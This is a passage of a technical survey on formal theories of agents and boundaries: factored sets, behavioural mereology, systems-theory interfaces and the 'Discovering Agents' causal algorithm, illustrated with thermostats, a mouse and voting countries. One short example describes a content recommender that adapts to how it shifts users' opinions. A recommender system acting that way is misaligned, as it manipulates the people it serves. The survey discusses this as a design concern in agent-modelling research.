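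The agent that moves in the three-cell world shows why the extra factorisations could matter. At step 1 it is in the left or right cell with a private bit, so the two cells have four possible joint states. These factor into two positions times two values of the bit. Dividing the cells can't produce this factorisation, because each cell has three possible states (empty, 0 or 1) and the full product would have nine. The factor "the agent's bit" follows the agent as it moves. But to define it we need a rule for reading the bit from whichever cell the agent is in, and Wentworth's travelling blanket had the same difficulty.

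Garrabrant prefers factorisations because some things worth modelling, such as genes, memes and algorithms, have no fixed set of atoms. He expects these "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones.

He also extends the idea to boundaries that have a state of their own. The inside and the outside then both include the boundary, so they must have the same boundary state and aren't independent. But for each boundary state $b$, any inside state that fits $b$ can occur with any outside state that fits it. This resembles a Markov blanket, but the independence concerns which combinations are possible rather than how probable they are.

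Critch, who defines boundaries by measuring leaks, agreed with the distinction but wanted different terms. He wanted "boundary" to cover social boundaries too, which are often hard to express as a division of particles. He proposed "part" and "partition" for things, and "factor" and "factorisation" for states. A boundary part is then $b$ in $v \sqcup b \sqcup e$, and a boundary factor is $B$ in $V \times B \times E$, where the letters stand for the inside, the boundary and the environment, in that order. Critch also suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorisations". Garrabrant accepted that "boundary" should cover both cases, but saw little benefit in renaming the frames.

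In the same discussion, a commenter observed that Cartesian frames provide a language for theories of agents, while Critch is looking for a condition that a system must meet to contain an agent. That seems right, and it explains why frames apply so widely. A language for such theories has to be able to describe even systems that should fail a test for agents, such as a gas in equilibrium.

### Two bits and their exclusive-or

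Finite factored sets turn factorisations into a theory of time. Start with a finite set of possible worlds. A variable is any way of sorting the worlds into groups, one group for each value. A factorisation is a set of variables, none of them constant, such that choosing one value for each always picks out exactly one world. Garrabrant then defines three relations:

- The **history** of a variable $X$, written $h(X)$, is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.
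- $X$ and $Y$ are **orthogonal** if their histories have no factor in common.
- $X$ is **before** $Y$ if $h(X)$ is contained in $h(Y)$, and strictly before it if $h(Y)$ also contains something more.

His first example is a pair of bits and their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ. To make this concrete, let one bit be the state of a room and the other a sensor reading, with warm as 1 and cold as 0. Their exclusive-or is then the error, which is 1 when the reading is wrong. There are four possible worlds, and any two of the three variables determine the third. Besides treating the whole world as a single factor, we can factor it in three ways:

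| Factors | Variable that comes later | History of that variable |
|---|---|---|
| Room and error | Reading | Room, error |
| Reading and error | Room | Reading, error |
| Room and reading | Error | Room, reading |

Independences can determine which row is right, even though the worlds alone don't. Suppose that the room is orthogonal to the error and that errors sometimes happen. The reading and the error determine the room, so $h(\text{room})$ lies within the union of their histories. Since the room is orthogonal to the error, $h(\text{room})$ is disjoint from $h(\text{error})$ and so lies entirely within $h(\text{reading})$. By the same argument, so does $h(\text{error})$, which isn't empty because the error isn't constant. The reading's history therefore contains both the room's history and the error's, so the room is strictly before the reading.

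Suppose the room is warm 70 percent of the time and the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, whatever the room's state. The error is then independent of the room but not of the reading, since a warm reading is wrong about 4.5 percent of the time and a cold one about 20.6 percent. A graph with only the room and the reading as nodes would fit these numbers with its arrow in either direction. Including the error as a variable settles which comes first, as long as the independence isn't a coincidence.

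### Why the theorem needs every distribution

If the room is warm exactly half the time, as in the frozen room, the error is independent of both the room and the reading. The argument would then put the room strictly before the reading and the reading strictly before the room, so at least one of these independences must be a coincidence that doesn't come from the factorisation.

We can see where the coincidence comes from by taking the room and the error as factors. Let $w$ and $c$ be the probabilities that the room is warm or cold, and $e$ and $k$ the probabilities that the reading is wrong or correct. A warm reading has probability $wk + ce$, and a warm reading that is wrong has probability $ce$. For the reading and the error to be independent, we need

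$$ce = (wk + ce)\,e.$$

Since $e + k = 1$, this reduces to $c = w$ if errors happen sometimes but not always. The independence depends on the exact probabilities and disappears if the room is warm even slightly more than half the time.

Garrabrant's fundamental theorem rules out such cases by considering every distribution in which the factors are independent of one another. It says that $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $Z$ exactly when

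$$P(x, z)\,P(y, z) = P(x, y, z)\,P(z)$$

for all values $x$, $y$ and $z$ under every such distribution. This is conditional independence in a form that avoids dividing by zero. The theorem plays the same role for factored sets as d-separation does for graphs.

The history of $X$ given $Z = z$ is the smallest set of factors that determines $X$ in the worlds where $Z = z$, such that knowing $z$ doesn't link any factor in the set to one outside it. $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $Z$ if these histories share no factors for any $z$. For example, if we know that the reading is warm, either the room is warm and the reading is correct, or the room is cold and the reading is wrong. This links the room and the error, so both have the history {room, error}. They therefore aren't orthogonal given the reading, just as two causes in a graph become dependent once we know their shared effect.

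The proof turns each event into a polynomial in the factors' probabilities, such as $wk + ce$ for a warm reading. If $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $Z$, each polynomial is a product of one part for the factors that $X$ depends on and another for the rest, and both sides of the equation contain the same parts. Conversely, if the equation holds for every distribution, it must be an identity between polynomials. Polynomials factor uniquely into pieces that can't be split further, and each piece of the polynomial for $z$ corresponds to a block of factors that $z$ links together. The identity then implies that no block matters to both $X$ and $Y$.

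### When one variable determines another

Many of the variables that we can define on a set of worlds determine one another. According to Garrabrant, Pearl's basic methods for inferring causes can't handle such variables without data from interventions.

The thermostat in the frozen room has the same problem. Once we know a sensor reading, the memory that copies it and the heater that copies the memory are independent, because both are fixed. But the graph has an arrow from memory to heater, and knowing the reading doesn't block it, so d-separation doesn't detect the independence. In a factored set, a variable that is constant given the reading has an empty conditional history, which correctly makes it orthogonal to everything given the reading.

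This also changes the question of whether the sensor or the memory is the thermostat's edge. If one always copies the other exactly, they sort the possible worlds in the same way and so count as one variable. That leaves only one candidate for the edge, but the theory can no longer distinguish the sensor from the memory or show that the sensor reading came first.

If the copying is noisy, the order reappears. Garrabrant's second example has three bits, which we can take to be the room, the reading and the memory. Suppose the room and the error are orthogonal, each is orthogonal to the memory given the reading but not otherwise, and the reading doesn't fully determine the memory. Then the room is strictly before the reading, and the reading is strictly before the memory.

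His model for this case has 12 underlying worlds but only eight combinations of visible bits. Its third factor has three values, which we can read as "the memory copies the reading", "the memory sticks at 0" and "the memory sticks at 1". Factored sets can therefore include hidden variables, so it isn't a problem if the set of visible worlds can't be factored. For instance, the five worlds in the umbrella example with the meteor have only the trivial factorisation, because five is prime.

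### From time order to boundaries

Factored sets come closer to finding structure than Cartesian frames do, because data about independences can rule out some factorisations. Searching through all factorisations would be infeasible even for a small set of worlds, since a set of 24 worlds has about $4.5 \times 10^{21}$ of them. The theory also does not mark any factor or group of factors as an agent, and it treats the room, the reading and the error alike as variables.

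Garrabrant also writes in *Boundaries vs Frames* that factored sets were largely an attempt to find the one correct factorisation, and that he now expects to need several frames that share no underlying factorisation. He adds in a comment that factored sets cannot express the direction of entanglement. This is a serious gap for boundaries, because Critch's distinction between the active and passive parts of a boundary depends on direction.

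The theory has no measure of distance, but we could try counting the factors that a later history adds to an earlier one. In the noisy thermostat, the reading adds one factor to the room's history and the memory adds another. This would count the places where chance enters, so a message copied perfectly a million times would be at distance zero from the original, whereas Wentworth's nested blankets would put it a million layers away.

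### A part is a way of observing the whole

Mereology is the study of parts and wholes. *Behavioral Mereology* (Smithe and Gavranović, 2019) explains a version developed by Brendan Fong, David Jaz Myers and David Spivak, in which a system is just its set of possible behaviours. A part is a way of observing the system that may miss some differences between those behaviours. A rabbit's heart is a part of the rabbit because every behaviour of the rabbit includes some behaviour of its heart. Someone observing only the heart can't tell whether the rabbit is running or frightened, because its pulse races either way.

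Parts constrain one another because they have to fit into the same whole. Let $s|_P$ be what part $P$ does when the whole does $s$. A behaviour $a$ of $P$ and a behaviour $b$ of $Q$ are compatible if

$$\text{there is some } s \text{ with } s|_P = a \text{ and } s|_Q = b.$$

The behaviour $a$ determines $b$ if every $s$ with $s|_P = a$ also has $s|_Q = b$. More generally, $a$ ensures a condition on $Q$ if the condition holds in every such $s$.

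Smithe and Gavranović use a bicycle as an example. The wheel can coast but can't turn more slowly than the pedals drive it, so the pedal speed $p$ and wheel speed $w$ satisfy $w \ge rp$, where $r$ depends on the gear. If $r = 3$, one turn of the pedals per second ensures at least three turns of the wheel, but is compatible with any higher speed. A stationary wheel ensures that nobody is pedalling forward. Ensuring is a relation between possible behaviours and has no direction of influence, so this doesn't mean that the wheel causes the pedals to stop.

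The same definitions can describe constraints over time. In another example, a rule determines next year's numbers of foxes and rabbits from this year's. We can then ask which starting numbers of foxes ensure that the rabbit population stays within given limits after some date.

For a finite set of behaviours, a part is the same as a variable in a factored set, since both sort the possibilities into groups. A part can therefore follow an agent as it moves. In the three-cell world, the agent's private bit is a part of the whole, even though the bit may be in either of two cells. But every other function of the whole's behaviour is also a part, including whether the left cell is empty. The definition allows an enormous number of parts and doesn't pick out the ones with natural boundaries.

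Smithe and Gavranović suggest, as a criterion for living things, that a self-maintaining system is a part that ensures its own compatibility with its environment. The criterion must require more than compatibility as defined above if it is to distinguish some parts from others. Every behaviour of any part comes from some behaviour of the whole, so it is always compatible with some possible behaviour of the environment.

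A bigger problem for real boundaries is that the theory covers only what is possible, not how likely it is. Two parts are disjoint if every behaviour of one is compatible with every behaviour of the other. In the frozen room, a single sensor reading can be warm or cold whatever the room's state, because errors are possible. The reading and the room therefore count as disjoint, although each carries information about the other. They would count as disjoint even if the sensor were wrong only once in a million readings. The theory also has no notion of distance, because parts constrain each other directly through the whole, with no layers in between to count.

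### Interfaces at the 2024 workshop

Researchers working on several of these approaches met at the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop in April 2024. *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, a participant's account from the Topos Institute, describes a small group revisiting a talk on the good regulator theorem, which concerns what a controller must represent to control something well. The group listed the talk's words and symbols and found that each member was translating even the basic ones into a different branch of mathematics. They wanted to discuss "boundary" but spent time negotiating what "system" meant.

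The group proposed fixing the basic vocabulary with Myers's double categorical systems theory, a general account of how systems connect to form larger ones. It has four main terms:

| Term | Meaning in the proposal | In the thermostat world |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A type of connection to the outside | Temperature comes in and a heater setting goes out |
| System | Something that has a given interface | Any device with those two connections |
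| Interaction | A pattern for joining interfaces into a new one | The wiring between thermostat and room |
| Systems interacting | The larger system that results from the joining | A heated room, open only to the weather |

The thermostat column is this report's illustration, not the group's. It shows that the theory starts with the boundary already drawn. Two thermostats with different insides can have the same interface, and the theory can describe what happens when we connect either one to a room. But it can't find the thermostat's interface in an undivided network of variables.

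The proposal was a starting point for a later workshop, and the account treats it as open to revision. It suggests a more concrete alternative, in which interfaces are boxes joined by directed wires. It also lists ideas that the four terms don't yet cover, including time, a system's state space, and what it means for something to be part of a system.

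## Finding agents by intervening on mechanisms

A heater that has jammed on and one that somebody deliberately keeps on can have the same interface and warm a room equally well. To tell them apart, we can change what the heater does and see whether anything responds. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers reacted to them differently. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, however well it stops the water, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

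*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition for AI systems and calls it "functional agency" because it concerns what a system does rather than any experience it may have.

### A node for every rule

To apply the definition to a graph, we need nodes for the rules as well as for the variables. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable $X$ has a second node $\tilde X$, its mechanism, which holds the rule that sets $X$ from its parents. Arrows can also run between mechanisms. These arrows may form loops, since two players can each choose a strategy in response to the other's, but arrows between ordinary variables may not. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) uses such graphs for games whose decisions are already labelled. Kenton and colleagues remove the labels and try to infer them.

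Their leading example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), ends up in one of the outer squares ($X$), and gets a utility $U$ of 1 if it finds cheese there and 0 if it doesn't. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

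$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Moving the cheese so that $q = 0.1$ swaps these two figures, and so does changing the ice so that $p = 0.25$. A mouse that learns of either change will go left instead.

The mouse can learn because we run the experiment many times. A change to a mechanism applies to every trial, so the mouse can adapt to it. A change to an ordinary variable, such as pushing the mouse to the left, happens in one trial after the mouse has finished learning, so it doesn't change the mouse's rule.

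The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each pair of nodes, hold all the others fixed and vary the first. If the second changes, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
2. For each arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ between mechanisms, set the rules of $W$'s children so that they ignore $W$. If $\tilde V$ can still respond to $\tilde W$, then $W$ matters for its own sake.
3. Restore those rules, and set the rules of $V$'s children so that they ignore $V$. If $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$, it was responding because of what $V$ brings about.
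4. Call an arrow "terminal" if it passes both tests. The variable it points to is a decision, and the one it comes from is a goal. Decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ passes both tests. The utility has no children to cut off, and if the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, the mouse would have no reason to respond to moved cheese. The arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ fails step 2, because the ice wouldn't matter to the mouse if finding cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position. The algorithm therefore labels the choice as a decision, the cheese as a goal, and the position as neither.

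Step 3 matters because some rules respond to other rules without serving any goal. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) models a predictor by letting the rule for its prediction depend on the agent's decision rule. If this dependence is automatic, the prediction will keep tracking the agent even when nothing depends on the prediction. The arrow between the two rules then fails step 3, so the algorithm doesn't count the prediction as a decision.

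### The rewired heater

If someone rewires the thermostat's heater so that it cools the room, the controller will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. The controller's rule hasn't changed, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

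Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually stays frozen after training, so it isn't an agent by this definition, but the training process is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight as well as an inconvenience, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them.

We can run the algorithm on one pass round the thermostat's loop. If we include only the finished device, no mechanism responds to any other, so the algorithm finds no agents. Suppose we also include designers who want a warm room. If they may redesign only the sensor, they can compensate for the rewired heater by reversing the sensor's readings. If they may redesign only the memory or only the heater's switch, they can reverse that instead. The algorithm holds the other rules fixed each time, so it labels all three as decisions of one agent, with the later room temperature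 as the goal.

These are exactly the parts we would call the thermostat. But the algorithm finds whatever the designers can adjust, so if they had also chosen the room's insulation, it would label that a decision too.

The rewiring also helps with a problem from Wentworth's account of optimisation at a distance. A controller whose goal is a warm room and one whose only goal is to have its heater on behave identically while the heater works. After the rewiring, only the first has a reason to switch the heater off.

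Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that this approach and several others describe agents from the outside without explaining what inside them starts an action. They argue that predicting behaviour is different from finding the mechanism behind it. The distinction is fair, although Kenton and colleagues' test relies on interventions, which reveal more than passive prediction does. In Ohmura and colleagues' model, an agent's beliefs and desires follow laws that aren't fixed by the laws of its parts, and they affect those parts through feedback control. But the model assumes the distinction between system and environment, so it doesn't help to find an agent's boundary.

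### What the theorems prove

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions:

1. Decisions and goals that are linked, directly or through others, all belong to one agent, and every decision can affect one of that agent's goals.
2. Every agent maximises its expected utility, whatever the experimenters do to the mechanisms.
3. An agent that is indifferent between several best rules always picks the same one.
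4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing to them.
5. Experimenters can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

The proof that the algorithm finds every decision starts with a path from the decision to a goal, with each variable along it set to copy the one before. The agent's choice then determines whether it gets 1 or 0. Reversing the last step makes the agent switch its choice, which reveals an arrow. If the decision's effects are cut off, every decision rule is equally good, so by assumption 3 the agent doesn't switch. Conversely, changing a variable that isn't a goal can't affect anyone's utility once its children ignore it, so it can't produce a terminal arrow.

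The theorem shows only that the algorithm can recover the agents in a world that already consists of perfect optimisers and variables that never adapt for the sake of their effects. It assumes, rather than shows, that everything that does adapt for the sake of its effects is an agent (assumption 4). Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds the decisions if the experiments give agents a reason and an opportunity to change their policies, but it may also label other variables as decisions. The graded measure of MacDermott and colleagues relaxes the second assumption by also covering agents that optimise imperfectly.

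The first assumption rules out some ordinary cases. If a robot and a human share a goal, the algorithm treats them as one agent. If agent A's choice affects only agent B's payoff, and B's choice determines A's payoff, the algorithm misses A.

Two further theorems are about converting between a mechanised graph and a game graph, which shows the decisions, goals and information but not the mechanisms. Under the same assumptions, converting a game graph to a mechanised graph and back returns the original. Converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back also returns the original, but only if every mechanism that responds to another has a terminal arrow pointing to it.

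A content recommender shows why the extra condition matters. An earlier proposal was to have it maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. But if the company builds its predictions from past clicks, a change in how people react to content changes the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. The system then adapts to how it influences people. This dependence appears in the mechanised graph but not in the game graph.

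### Two agents or one

In actor-critic learning, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic tries to predict the reward for each action accurately, and an actor chooses actions to maximise the predicted reward. The agent-finding algorithm identifies both as agents, though neither has the reward itself as its goal. But if actions start to have different effects, the critic changes its predictions and the actor changes its behaviour in response, so together they pursue the reward. Kenton and colleagues drew a simpler graph with one agent and called it accurate, but didn't prove that it was.

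Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply the proof. They extend causal abstraction, which also came up as a way of handling agents that move, to cover mechanisms. If $\tau$ translates detailed outcomes into simpler ones and $\omega$ does the same for changes to mechanisms, the simple model is a valid abstraction when, for every permitted change $\tilde y$,

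$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V);\, \tilde y\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*;\, \omega(\tilde y)\big).$$

The one-agent graph meets this condition, and its single agent chooses the best action for the actual reward.

They also prove a limit on what grouping can create. Suppose that a simple model is a valid abstraction of a detailed one, and that for each setting of the simple model's mechanisms, some change to the detailed model produces it. If a variable in the simple model consists of parts whose rules never respond to other rules, and the translation keeps different values of that variable's inputs distinct, then the variable isn't a "non-trivial" agent. (They need this term because anything maximises a utility function that is the same for every outcome.) Under these conditions, bundling the finished thermostat's sensor, memory and heater into one variable doesn't produce an agent.

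As an illustration, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much each country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to map those changes to changes in the five countries' utility functions. They then tested how well the outcomes matched those of five countries each acting as a single agent, and compared the results with a baseline that always predicts the outcome under the original preferences.

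| Voting method | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for the costs they impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Randomly chosen dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The result for median voting is the most informative. For the first method, the change in preferences was already known to affect national utilities in the way the model assumes. Under random dictatorship, much of the error may come from the random choice of dictator, so the poor score isn't clear evidence that the country lacks a goal.

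### The choice of variables

All of this starts from a list of variables that someone has chosen. Kenton and colleagues show what difference the list makes with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
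| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The abstract of the journal version, Kenton et al., *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, claims to discover agents only "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether a system is an agent always depends on prior choices about its boundary, the causal variables, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work. Dependence on a model doesn't make every answer equally good. The three descriptions of the thermometer are compatible, and in each of them somebody makes something for a purpose.

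Their point about adaptation is harder to answer. A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but it follows the same rule throughout. Kenton and colleagues can reply that only a change in the rule counts, but someone has to decide what belongs to the rule. In a comment on *Discovering Agents* (2022), zac_kenton's forum post about the paper, Ryan Carey noted that the idea works well when the variables are already neatly divided into ordinary ones and mechanisms.

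The mouse example shows how much the algorithm's result depends on that division. Kenton and colleagues obtain this kind of graph from a repeated game by dropping the earlier rounds and merging the copies of each rule. Suppose we instead keep the earlier rounds and treat the mouse's memory of them as an ordinary variable. The mouse then always follows the same rule of going where it remembers finding cheese. The algorithm finds no decision because it holds the memory fixed while it moves the cheese.

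Even with a good list of variables, the algorithm doesn't locate an agent in space. It can label the mouse's choice a decision, but it can't determine whether the mouse includes its whiskers or the air in its lungs. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin suggested *Discovering Agents* as a possible way for an AI system to detect people's blankets. He asked a member of the research group behind it whether the method could find agents in the real world, and remembers the answer as roughly "yeah possibly". To get from a decision to a blanket, we would still need to know which physical variables carry out the decision rule.

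### Running the experiments

The basic version of the algorithm also needs an extremely large number of experiments. A world with 50 ordinary variables has 100 nodes once we add the mechanisms, and so 9,900 possible arrows. To rule out one arrow, we have to try every combination of settings for the other 98 nodes. Even with only two settings per node, that is about $3 \times 10^{29}$ experiments.

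Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist if we make further assumptions. In a reply posted as zac_kenton to a question about how much computation the algorithm needs, Kenton suggested merging variables. He expected that this wouldn't change whether a model contains any agency, but had no results to support this. The paper warns that merging might affect whether the algorithm discovers agents.

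Some of the experiments are impossible outside a simulation. Nobody can make the weather follow an arbitrary rule, or change a person's surroundings thousands of times and wait for them to adjust. With people, we can often describe the change and ask what they would do, though this tests only what they say. Software is a better candidate because we can easily rerun it under altered rules.

Adaptation can also take longer than the experiment. Suppose that sugar became poisonous to the bacteria in Wentworth's tray. A single cell would probably keep swimming toward it, just as the finished thermostat keeps switching on its rewired heater. Over many generations, natural selection might reverse this response. Someone who watched for only an hour would therefore find no agent in the tray, but given enough time they might find one consisting of the bacteria and the process of selection that shaped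 them.
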